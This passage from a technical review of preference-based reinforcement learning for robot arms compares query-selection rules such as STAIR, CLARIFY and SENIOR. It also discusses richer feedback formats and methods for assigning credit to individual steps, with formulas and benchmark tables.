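exp(f(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ, yⱼ))

along with the corresponding fraction for matching each yᵢ to its own xᵢ. The score has the form f(x, y) = c(y) − d(x, y). The term c(y) accounts for how common a state is. Without it, a state that every attempt passes through would seem close to everything. After training, d approximates the successor distance. STAIR keeps retraining the network on fresh attempts and then discards them, so that the distances follow the current policy.

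The distance applies to single states, while a query contains two clips. STAIR therefore averages four distances between their endpoints:

D(A, B) = ¼ · [ d(A_start, B_start) + d(A_end, B_end) + d(A_start, B_end) + d(A_end, B_start) ]

This rough example measures distance in steps and assumes that the arm can retrace its path as fast as it went. Clip A covers steps 0 to 50 of a typical attempt. If clip B covers steps 5 to 55, the four distances are 5, 5, 55 and 45, and the average is 27.5. If B covers steps 100 to 150 instead, the distances are 100, 100, 150 and 50, and the average is 100, so STAIR would favour the first pair.

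The average is 25 for two clips of steady movement from step 0 to step 50, even if the clips are identical, and almost 0 for two clips in which the gripper hovers in one place. Luan and colleagues include the start-to-end distances to favour clips that stay within one stage, but these distances also favour clips in which little happens.

All four distances also run from A to B, and the direction can matter. Myers and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide back down. Similarly, an arm that holds the sponge may rarely return to reaching for it, so the distance from a pushing clip to a reaching clip can be much larger than the reverse. Swapping the clips could therefore change the pair's average.

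More fundamentally, the method measures how far apart states are in time, not whether they belong to the same stage. The last moment of reaching and the first moment of grasping may be one step apart, while the two ends of the reach may be 50 steps apart. Luan and colleagues derive upper and lower limits for D that rise as the clips become less aligned. But the ranges for matched and mismatched pairs can overlap, so a matched pair doesn't always have the smaller distance. That would be guaranteed only if states in different stages were always further apart than states in the same stage, which isn't true at any boundary the robot crosses smoothly.

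Luan and colleagues checked the result against their own judgement. For each task, they gave 50 answers on whether two clips showed the same stage, without knowing which method had picked the pair. They judged that more of STAIR's pairs than PEBBLE's showed the same stage. In one of PEBBLE's pairs, one clip showed the arm closing a window and the other showed the window already closed.

### How the selection score works

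Matching alone could produce dull questions, such as two nearly identical reaches. STAIR therefore combines the distance with the disagreement among three reward models. It samples many candidate pairs, scales the distance D and the disagreement U to lie between 0 and 1, and selects the pairs with the highest score:

I = (c_stage − D) · (c_state + U)

In the main experiments, c_stage was 2 and c_state was 0.1. Consider two candidates from the sponge task:

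- One clip shows reaching and the other shows pushing. The distance is 0.9 and the disagreement is 1, so the score is (2 − 0.9) × (0.1 + 1) = 1.21.
- Both clips show grasping. The distance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.5, so the score is (2 − 0.2) × (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.08.

The mismatched pair gets the higher score. With these settings, disagreement can change the score by a factor of eleven, but the distance can change it by at most a factor of two. STAIR is therefore closer to ordinary disagreement-based selection with a mild preference for matched clips than to a filter that removes mismatched ones.

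Setting c_stage to 1 makes the preference much stronger, because the first factor can then fall to zero. The same two candidates would score 0.11 and 0.48, so the matched pair would win. Luan and colleagues tried this setting with c_state at 0.1. Success was almost unchanged on door opening (99.9% against 100%) and slightly lower on sweeping a block into a hole (88% against 91%), though the latter difference was well within the variation between runs. So stricter matching brought no visible benefit, although door opening left no room for improvement.

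### Does STAIR need fewer labels?

The main experiments used six Meta-World tasks and a button-pushing task from RoboDesk, another simulated benchmark. A scripted teacher labelled two-second clips without errors. STAIR outperformed PEBBLE and four other methods on all seven tasks. Luan and colleagues varied the number of labels on door opening, with five runs for each setting:

| Labels | Success with STAIR | Success with PEBBLE |
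|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% (± 23) | 20% (± 18) |
| 2,000 | 78% (± 12) | 29% (± 17) |
| 5,000 | 100% (± 0) | 86% (± 13) |
| 10,000 | 99.9% (± 0.1) | 92.5% (± 6.5) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. The gap is widest at 2,000 labels, where its size is unlikely to be due to chance. But 5,000 labels would take one person roughly four to seven hours at the pace of the 2017 labellers.

Mismatched clips don't make judgements harder for a scripted teacher, so easier judgements can't explain this gain. But the teacher does have something like a stage reward bias, because Meta-World's reward typically rises as the task progresses. The experiments therefore support the idea that mismatched pairs waste information when the labeller consistently favours later stages, though they don't show how much real people would benefit.

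With 10% of the labels wrong, STAIR still reached 99.9% on door opening with 5,000 labels, compared with 91% for PEBBLE. PEBBLE did better with these errors than with perfect labels (86%), which shows how much an average over five runs can vary. Matching stages didn't prevent a large drop on sweeping, the harder task. With 10,000 labels, STAIR fell from 91% with perfect labels to 49% with 10% of them wrong, while PEBBLE reached 30% at the same error rate.

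In other tests, two variants of the method did worse than the average of four distances. One used the time step instead of the successor distance. The other used the successor distance to place each state along a single line, then compared how much the two clips overlapped. Performance also fell when the distance network was updated less often, which supports basing distances on the current policy.

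STAIR also outperformed PEBBLE on walking and running, which have no obvious stages to match. Luan and colleagues suggest that STAIR creates an automatic curriculum. Early in training, a four-legged robot falls often, so the states before and after a fall are close together, and the questions are about falling. Once the robot is steady, it rarely moves between those states, so the distance between them grows and the questions shift to different ways of walking.

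This is plausible but untested in the paper. It also complicates the explanation for the manipulation results, since a method that helps without clear stages may succeed at door opening partly for reasons other than stage matching. An experiment that kept the curriculum but mismatched the stages would help separate the effect of the curriculum from that of stage matching.

### What would other selection rules ask?

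For the sponge task, a good question might compare a firm grasp with one that slips, because both clips show the same stage and the difference is visible. Other selection rules tend to ensure only one of these properties, or neither.

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual rule for choosing clips to compare, which picks pairs on which reward models disagree, favours clips of nearly equal value. If the models' estimates of the difference between two clips range from −1 to 1, their predicted preferences range from 27% to 73%. If the estimates range from 4 to 6, the predictions all lie between 98% and 99.8%, so the models appear to agree. On the sponge task, the rule might pick two almost identical grasps. Mu and colleagues also found that human labels matched the true reward less often as the clips' returns got closer.

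Their argument assumes that the models' errors are equally large for every clip. Models trained on few clips of pushing will probably make larger errors on those clips, so selecting pairs by disagreement may favour pairs that show a reach and a push. This could explain why researchers have blamed the same rule both for selecting pairs that are too similar and for selecting pairs from different stages.

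To get clearer pairs, S-EPOA first trains the robot, without any reward, to perform distinct behaviours, or *skills*. It then favours pairs whose skills have different predicted returns and on which the reward models disagree. For example, a pair might be easy to judge because one clip shows the arm sweeping over the table and the other shows it pecking at the sponge. But the largest difference in predicted return may well be between a skill that only reaches and one that pushes, which is the kind of pair STAIR is designed to avoid.

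S-EPOA outperformed competing methods on most of the walking and running tasks and did well on three Meta-World tasks. In these tests, the scripted teacher answered at random when two whole attempts had similar returns. S-EPOA selects for a difference in those returns, so the tests suited it.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the "too similar to compare" answers that other methods discard. It trains a network to place such clips close together on a kind of map, and to place clips far apart when the labeller could choose between them. It then favours new pairs at distances where past labellers usually gave a clear answer, and among those it picks the pairs with the most disagreement. The method works with a fixed collection of recorded attempts. On the sponge task it would avoid pairing two identical grasps, but it could still pair a reach with a push, since people can easily choose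 between them.

The experiments also show that choosing only the clearest questions can lower the robot's success rate. When Mu and colleagues always chose the pairs most likely to get a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suggest this happened because the questions had become too alike.

CLARIFY had the best results on most tasks, but it did poorly on those where the arm has to pick up an object and then use it. When the scripted teacher skipped comparisons that were too close to call, CLARIFY reached 29% on closing a box with a lid, 27% on hammering and 24% on inserting a peg. The same learning algorithm with the true reward reached 95%, 72% and 88%, and asking clearer questions did not close most of that gap.

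In a small test on a walking task, people gave clear answers to 63% of CLARIFY's questions, against 53% for a disagreement-based method. Their answers to CLARIFY's questions also agreed with the true reward more often (87% against 67%). *SPEAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to automatic labelling by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Before asking the model about a pair, SPEAR predicts whether it will be able to answer.

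A question can also be irrelevant to what the robot is doing now. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its supervisor is asked about avoiding harm to people. The paper's method, QPA, picks random clips from only the most recent attempts, typically the last ten. If the sponge arm has just begun to touch the sponge, the supervisor compares clips of those attempts rather than of the arm's aimless waving an hour ago. But each attempt may still run from reaching to pushing, so the two clips can easily show different stages.

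Hu and colleagues found that QPA outperformed PEBBLE on six walking, running and standing tasks and three manipulation tasks. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) independently compared the two methods on six Meta-World tasks and found no overall advantage, with both averaging 53%. QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%).

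SENIOR first keeps the pairs in which the gripper moves most, then chooses those in which the two clips move in different directions. This removes clips of a hovering gripper, which STAIR's distance tends to favour. On the sponge task, however, it could easily pair a downward reach with a sideways push. It may also discard the grasp, because closing the fingers hardly changes the gripper's position.

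Even so, SENIOR performed well. With 250 to 1,000 scripted labels per task, it averaged 86% success when added to PEBBLE and 97% when added to a stronger method. Part of the improvement comes from an extra reward for exploring states that resemble those in the labelled clips. Ni and colleagues tested the selection rule and the exploration reward separately and found that the selection rule mattered most for locking a door, while exploration mattered most for pressing a handle. They also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, 20 times per task. SENIOR opened a door 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the best competing method.

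These success rates can't be used to rank SENIOR against STAIR. PEBBLE opened the simulated door 60% of the time with 1,000 labels in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, but only 29% of the time with 2,000 labels in those by Luan and colleagues. The two teams used different learning rates and selection rules for PEBBLE, and those choices may affect the success rates as much as the methods they were testing.

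## What else can people be asked?

STAIR and the other selection rules change which clips people see, but they still ask which of two clips is better. On a task with several steps, the answer often mixes several judgments together, and asking for more detail addresses this more directly. People can compare attempts on several named qualities, give a reason for their choice, say what the robot should do differently, or take over the controls when it goes wrong.

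Some of these question formats have produced large gains on physical robots. It is harder to tell how much of the gain is due to the format, because a new format usually comes with a new way of training the policy.

### Comparing attempts on named qualities

In Torne and colleagues' Freeform Preference Learning, a person watches two complete attempts side by side and compares them on several *axes*, such as speed or careful placement. On each axis, the person picks the better attempt or calls the two equal. The program drops the "equal" labels.

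In the earlier sponge example, an overall preference for attempt B could teach the reward model to penalise good grasps. Asking about the grasp and the push separately lets the person say that A has the better grasp and B the better push, so one pair gives a correct signal about both. The answers still don't show how much grasp quality the person would give up for a better push.

The reward model takes the name of the axis as an input. For an attempt τ with observations o₁ to o_T, its score on axis l is a sum over *prefixes*, meaning the attempt up to each moment:

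r(τ, l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁…o₂, l) + … + g(o₁…o_T, l)

Here g is a neural network, and the prefixes give it the memory it needs to judge the order of steps. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to each axis separately, with σ as the logistic function:

Loss = −Σ log σ( r(preferred attempt, l) − r(other attempt, l) )

The sum runs over all pairs and all the axes that people judged for each pair. On the physical robot, g was a pretrained vision-language model, and its input included a question such as "What is the score for speed?" A model trained on English text can treat "fast" and "efficient" as nearly the same axis. The simulated experiments used a fixed output for each axis instead, so they don't test this use of language.

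Torne and colleagues then trained a *reward-conditioned policy*. It learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, and receives that attempt's scores as an extra input:

Loss = −Σ log π( aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(τ, l₁), …, l_K, r(τ, l_K) )

The policy π learns which actions go with, say, a high score for speed and a low one for hygiene. To get good behaviour, an operator asks for high scores on every axis. The operator chooses these target scores instead of weights for combining the axes, but a target far above anything in the data may produce unpredictable behaviour. The robot can then make new attempts for people to compare.

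### How much do named qualities help?

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a physical arm, running each policy 20 times. The table compares it with a version that learned from overall preferences, and with *filtered imitation*, which copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The overall-preference version received fewer labels than the freeform one on folding shorts and about as many on the other tasks.

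| Task | Freeform preferences | Overall preferences | Filtered imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Placing a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) covers only the physical tasks, although the abstract also mentions the two simulated ones. The cube task increases the gap. It tests whether an operator can choose one of three bowls by requesting a high score on that bowl's axis, but the other methods had no such axis and placed the cube almost at random. Without this task, the gain over filtered imitation is still 33 points.

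The toast task illustrates why asking for an overall preference can fail. The robot may pick up the toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. People may disagree about which attempt is better overall but agree on which is cleaner. This was the only physical task on which annotators named the axes. They compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 names, which the researchers reduced to five axes for the policy. The researchers chose the axes in advance for the other three tasks, so most of the evidence is about asking people several questions, not about letting them come up with the questions.

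The advantage nearly disappears on the simulated task that depends most clearly on order. The robot had to put bread in one box and then a can in another, without dropping either. Annotators compared 70 pairs on five axes, including the order. With freeform preferences, the robot succeeded 84% of the time (± 9), compared with 79% (± 6) with the same number of overall preferences. These are averages of three runs with standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

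The method used to train the policy made a much bigger difference on this task. *Weighted regression*, which gives more weight to imitating attempts with high average scores, reached only 18% with the same five-axis reward. A reward-conditioned policy trained with overall preferences therefore did far better than weighted regression with detailed preferences.

The strongest evidence from simulation for separate axes comes from a task in which the robot places a nut on a peg. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked for a fast placement on the right, the freeform policy took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on an equal number of overall preferences. The freeform policy had combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the destination of the right-peg ones.

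Torne and colleagues also say that only their method does well when the operator switches the target to the left peg. But in their detailed results, policies trained on overall preferences placed the nut on the left peg 96% to 97% of the time, though they needed over 370 steps, compared with 242 for the freeform policy.

The paper also argues that named axes give denser rewards, which would help identify the steps that mattered. Its evidence is one example of a robot setting a table. The score for each item changed around the time the robot placed it, while the overall reward jumped near the end, when the robot had not just completed a step. This is encouraging, but the policy received only each attempt's total score on each axis, so the timing of rewards within an attempt can't directly explain the higher success rates. The axes also named the plates, cup and cutlery separately, so the researchers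 had supplied a list of subtasks even though nobody marked when each one began.

### When the reward model learns the wrong feature

A reward model trained on comparisons of grasp quality may learn to score a different feature. If every good grasp in the data happens near the left edge of the table, the model can predict people's choices from the gripper's position alone. Researchers call this *causal confusion*, because the model relies on a feature that accompanies the preferred behaviour but isn't the reason people prefer it.

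Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem. They trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The models predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, yet the policies trained on them did badly:

| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
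|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave the highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head. Almost no recorded attempts put the spoon there, so the test comparisons didn't reveal the error, but it appeared when the robot maximised the learned reward.

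More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this error. Correcting it required attempts in which the two features did not vary together, or some other indication of which one mattered.

### Asking people for a reason

People can also be asked to explain a choice, which can show which feature they care about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one. The choices fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red boxes equally well. Adding "because the box is larger" shows that the preference is for large boxes.

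Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to convert the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable network converts the attempt into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is the product φ·θ. The method then splits this reward into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

r_reason = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ)

r_rest = φ·θ − r_reason

Training fits the person's choice using only r_reason. The stricter version of the method adds a term that makes r_rest equal for the two clips, so that colour can't explain the choice. The looser version lets r_rest differ, but favours a larger difference in r_reason. Both versions also limit r_reason's share of the total reward.

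Under this formula, a reason that has little in common with the task description has almost no influence on the reward, because ψ·θ is close to zero. This could happen with "because it grips the sponge in the middle" when the task is simply "clean the table".

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with two cubes, where the robot had to handle the larger one. Colour always matched size during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. With two training tasks, a reward model trained without reasons predicted 60% of the picking comparisons correctly after the swap, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe predicted 82%. When the models used camera images instead of exact positions, the figures were 17% and 71%. The 17% is well below chance, which suggests the model trained without reasons had mostly learned colour.

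People may not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons. In the cube tests, the reason was always that the cube was larger, and the task description already contained the words "the larger cube". People's explanations would be more varied and sometimes wrong.

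A preference is also harder to explain with one reason when the task has several steps. Suppose a person prefers sponge attempt B "because it pushes better", although A has the better grasp. If the method can separate the two qualities perfectly, the loss terms that use this comparison, in either version, pull the grasp weight towards zero but not below it. The reason prevents the robot from learning to avoid good grasps, but the robot needs another comparison to learn that they are valuable.

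Hwang and colleagues also trained reward models on three Meta-World tasks with varied reasons, such as keeping a firm grasp while moving towards the goal. They then tested the models on a new task, picking up an object and placing it. Accuracy rose from 55% without reasons to at most 66% with them.

People can also watch a single attempt and say how it should change, as in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). The method treats each remark as a preference for the requested change over the changes other remarks would have requested, then fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model. People don't have to compare two clips from different stages, but the method needs a model that can connect a remark like "hold it more firmly" to the robot's movements.

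### Turning a remark into reward code

Language models can also turn a remark into a reward function. In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person watches the robot and writes a remark such as "no, get it to the center." One model uses images and earlier remarks to work out what "it" and "the center" refer to, then divides the new goal into stages. A second model writes code that rewards each stage. The system trains several policies on variants of this code and shows videos of the results, and the person picks a favourite.

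Srivastava and colleagues hired annotators through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The annotators gave 116 remarks in 35 sequences, each remark responding to the robot's latest behaviour in one of five simulated settings. They were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the remarks, and the policies had an average success rate of 87%. The satisfaction score was 22% lower in a version that didn't divide tasks into stages. This supports planning the stages before writing code.

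The success rate measures how often the robot meets the condition in the generated code, so a system can ignore a remark, keep the old reward and still score highly. Annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. One annotator, who wanted the robot to push a ball, preferred a policy with a success rate of zero. It pushed the ball gently but never moved it to the target, while the rejected policies succeeded by picking the ball up.

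Annotators were more satisfied with ROSETTA than with two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, especially when they changed the goal. When they only wanted a correction, the earlier systems did about as well. Each system had only one round to respond, although Eureka and Text2Reward were designed to refine a fixed goal over several rounds.

The system also had trouble with instructions that depend on memory. The researchers asked annotators not to request behavior such as pausing above a ball and then continuing down, because the reward code had little or no access to earlier states. The most successful robots paused above the ball and stayed there. For the longer tasks, the policy combined ready-made skills instead of learning every movement. In a small test on a physical arm that arranged cubes, success averaged 72.5% after the first remark and 80% after the second.

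An engineer can read and edit generated code. But as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, much of the difficulty moves to dividing up the task and getting reliable information about the scene.

### Treating a takeover as a preference

People who supervise a physical robot often take control when it is about to make a mistake. Each takeover implies a comparison, because the person has rejected the robot's proposed action and chosen another in the same state. Both actions belong to the same stage, so stage misalignment can't occur.

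Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use these comparisons alongside a reward of 1 for completing the task. A *critic*, which is a network that estimates the future return Q of an action, compares the person's action with one from the current policy. The result sets a target for a gate β, which controls how strongly the person's choice affects training in each state s:

β_target(s) = σ( Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's action) )

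The policy then minimises β(s) times the difference between its action's distance from the person's action and its distance from the rejected one. This moves the policy towards what the person did. A separate term pushes β towards zero in states the robot handled without help.

The gate is not very selective. If we ignore the bonus for varied actions, a single reward of 1 keeps Q roughly between 0 and 1, so the target can range only from about 0.27 to 0.73. The target is still 0.5 when the policy's action is as good as the person's, so the guidance doesn't switch off then.

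Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a physical arm. With it, the arm pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its goal in 70%, and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best competing method, which partly imitates people's corrections, reached 100%, 46% and 66%. OHP-RL's lead on the sandbag task grew when people only moved the arm to safety instead of showing it how to continue. Its success rate fell to 52%, while the other method's fell to 30%.

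On the bell task, replacing the learned gate with a constant of 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%. Training the gate towards a constant target still gave 100% success, though with slower movements, so the critic's comparison was not necessary for success on this easy task. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks are harder to learn, because the robot must act correctly through a longer series of uncertain interactions.

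When a person rescues a failing attempt, the robot's earlier mistakes can look useful. Suppose the arm knocks the sponge away, and a person takes over and finishes wiping 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, standard training gives the knock a value of about 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36, because success followed it.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that tries to remove this undeserved credit. A progress model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. If the estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks a bad stretch, which ends when progress recovers or the person steps in.

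PACT then checks whether the critic rates the robot's rejected action above the person's. If it does, PACT calls the difference A and subtracts part of it from the training target for each step of the bad stretch:

corrected target = usual target − w · A

The weight w rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, since the last actions before a takeover are the most likely to have caused it. If the critic already scores the person's action higher than the rejected one, A is zero and the targets stay the same. PACT also trains the policy directly, moving it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

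On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an established method that also learns from takeovers. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. People also had to intervene less, during 32% of the robot's steps instead of 47%.

In another test, on inserting a block, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the credit correction. This supports correcting credit before a takeover, but it comes from a single task, and HIL-SERL was the only competing method in the main experiments. The progress model may also fail when a task requires going back or repeating a movement. If the arm has to return to the bucket to rinse the sponge, PACT could wrongly count this as lost progress.

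### What does each format cost?

Only Torne and colleagues measured labelling time directly. Each overall preference took about 1.85 times as long as each freeform label, because people could answer several freeform questions after watching the same two videos. At that rate, answering five questions about a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

| What the person does | Main cost | Ambiguity it reduces |
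|---|---|---|
| Compares attempts on named qualities | Several answers per pair | Which quality is better in each attempt |
| Gives a preference and a reason | A sentence for some of the pairs | Which feature decided the choice |
| Describes a change to the behaviour | A remark, then waiting for new policies to train | What the robot should do next |
| Takes control | Constant supervision and skilled steering | Which action was wrong, and in what state |

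Takeovers demand the most from people. On PACT's hardest task, training lasted 122 minutes and the person controlled 47% of the steps, or nearly an hour of steering if the steps took equal time. Takeovers also require someone who can do the task through the controls, whereas people can compare two attempts at a task they couldn't do themselves.

For a long task with known stages, it is probably best to start by asking people to compare attempts on named qualities, since they can judge the grasp and the push separately after watching each attempt once. Asking for the reasons behind a preference would be more useful when the reward model seems to rely on the wrong feature. But a person who says that attempt A has the better grasp doesn't say when the grasp succeeded or which movement made it better. Letting people take over from the robot shows when they stepped in, though the mistake that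 made them do so may have happened many steps earlier.

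## Which moments earned the preference?

A preference between two clips applies to every step in both, even if only the grasp decided it, and the standard reward model gives all those steps equal credit. Some methods give certain steps more weight. Others change what the step scores represent, or train the policy on whole clips so that it doesn't depend on any single step's score. The most striking gain on a hard manipulation task came from comparing each step with one expert demonstration, although this method may underweight serious mistakes.

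### Why every step gets equal credit

Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B, and let Δ be the difference between their total scores, R(A) − R(B). The loss for this comparison is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. Because R(A) is a plain sum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score rₜ of any step in clip A is

∂Loss/∂rₜ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The gradient for any step in clip B has the same size and the opposite sign. The right-hand side is the same for every step, so training raises the score for closing the gripper only as strongly as the score for an idle moment before it. The size of the gradient falls from 0.5 when the totals are equal to about 0.05 when they differ by 3.

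Training can separate the credit for individual steps only when the comparisons contain different combinations of them. Suppose clip A shows a reach, a grasp and a twist of the wrist, and clip B shows the same reach, a miss and a pause. The person prefers A because of the grasp. The reach occurs in both clips, so the changes to its score cancel out, but the grasp and the twist gain equal credit. The person then compares two clips that share a reach and a miss, one ending in a twist and the other in a pause, and rates them equal. Training on this answer brings the scores for the twist and the pause back together, while the grasp keeps its advantage over the miss.

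*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) describes the ambiguity about which steps earned a preference using a matrix with one row per comparison. Each row has positive entries for the steps in the preferred clip, negative entries for those in the rejected clip and zeros elsewhere. If a change to the step scores, weighted by these entries, adds up to zero in every row, no prediction changes, so the comparisons can't show whether the change is right. The analysis concerns policies, but the same algebra applies to rewards. For example, 100 comparisons of 64-step clips can contain 12,800 different steps. If each step had its own score, at least 12,700 independent changes would go undetected.

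A neural network has less freedom than this because it tends to give similar scores to similar states. It fills in the missing information based on how similar the states are, without evidence about what the person liked.

### Why learned rewards come out nearly flat

This equal credit can explain why Gao and colleagues found nearly flat scores within clips of a robot closing a box. In a peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard model scored most steps at about 0.4 to 0.5.

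Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the loss stops pushing two clips apart once the preferred one has the higher total. The formula shows that this is incorrect. The gradient is still almost 0.5 when the difference between the totals is just above zero, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite difference.

Suppose instead that both clips have 64 steps, each with its own score, and all the scores start at zero. If training changes every score by the same amount, up in the preferred clip and down in the rejected one, the clips' totals differ by 3 once the steps score 0.023 and −0.023 respectively. The model then assigns 95% probability to the person's choice, even though the scores don't vary within either clip. By this point the gradient is about a tenth of its original size, so any later change is slow.

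Flat scores don't always prevent learning. With 100 labels, the standard model led to 92% success at opening a drawer and 98% at pulling a lever, but only 1.6% at closing the box. Knowing roughly which clips are better may be enough for the easier tasks.

### Can attention find the important steps?

Early attempts to weight the steps used *transformers*, neural networks that process sequences. A transformer calculates *attention weights*, which control how much each part of the sequence contributes to a result.

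Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum of scores with a weighted one:

R(A) = Σ wₜ · rₜ

The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, so it can account for the order of events. The weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, and the weights add up to one. The gradient for each step's reward is now multiplied by wₜ, so the steps no longer get equal credit.

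But the network learns both the weights and the rewards from the same comparisons. A step with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 2 contributes exactly as much as one with a weight of 0.25 and a reward of 4, so the comparisons may not determine which is right. The difference matters because policy training discards the weights and uses only the rewards, so the policy would receive 2 in one case and 4 in the other.

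Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, giving 100 to 1,000 answers per dataset. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, their method scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for the true reward. A model with memory but equal weights scored 24, so memory alone doesn't explain the gain. The benefit was much smaller on two manipulation tasks, lifting an object and moving a can, where success averaged 75%, compared with 73% for the standard model.

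The attention weights rose sharply at moments that seem important, such as when the walking robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. These examples are encouraging, but they only show which steps the network used to predict a person's choice, and those may differ from the steps that caused it. If the arm always pauses after a good grasp, the network could predict people's choices equally well by attending to the pause instead of the grasp.

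Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, took the weights from a separate *world model*, a transformer that learns to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. They assumed that the steps most useful for this prediction are also those that people notice when they judge a clip. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds up the reward model's scores for a clip to get a total G, then divides the total in proportion to the attention weights αₜ:

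target for step t = αₜ · G

An extra loss term pulls each step's score towards a target, which is the step's weight times the total. If the total is 10 and a step has a weight of 0.6, its target is 6. The usual loss still fits the scores to the comparisons.

With scripted labels, Hindsight PRIOR had an average normalised success rate of 0.66 on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE. A version that divided the total equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, which suggests that the attention weights caused much of the gain. But the weights could not replace preferences. When Verma and Metcalf made the extra loss term dominate training, the policy learned nothing.

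Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the steps that matter for a world model's predictions may not matter to a person. For example, if the arm bumps the table, the bump may help predict where every object will be next, but the person may not care about it. A slight tilt of the sponge may matter a great deal to the person while hardly changing the prediction.

The method also has trouble with clips that contain both good and bad steps, because every target has the same sign as the clip's total. Suppose the arm grasps the sponge well and then drops it, and the clip's total is −2. If the grasp has a weight of 0.5 and the drop 0.4, their targets are −1 and −0.8. The extra loss term then penalises the good grasp more than the drop.

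### Comparing each step with an expert

An expert demonstration provides information that the comparisons lack. Gao and colleagues use it in Search-Based Preference Weighting, or SPW, which gives more weight to steps that resemble something the expert did. For each step in a clip, a search finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ to it. The weight is then

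wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the clip. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest steps. With τ = 0.5, distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 give weights of about 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. The clip's total is the weighted sum of its step rewards, as in Preference Transformer, but the weights are fixed before training on the comparisons. The reward model therefore can't change them to fit people's answers.

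Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks, using one demonstration and 100 or 200 scripted labels for each task. The policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. The table shows success on five of the tasks, averaged over five runs. The *listwise* method builds rankings of several clips instead of treating each pair separately.

| Task | Labels | Standard model | Preference Transformer | Listwise method | SPW |
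|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 100 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 46.8% |
| | 200 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Unplugging a peg | 100 | 32.8% | 32.4% | 34.8% | 45.2% |
| | 200 | 28.4% | 32.4% | 39.6% | 63.2% |
| Sweeping | 100 | 40.4% | 0.0% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| | 200 | 23.2% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 74.8% |
| Pulling a handle | 100 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| | 200 | 27.4% | 24.8% | 65.4% | 59.0% |
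| Pulling a lever | 100 | 98.0% | 75.6% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
| | 200 | 95.2% | 72.8% | 93.2% | 98.4% |

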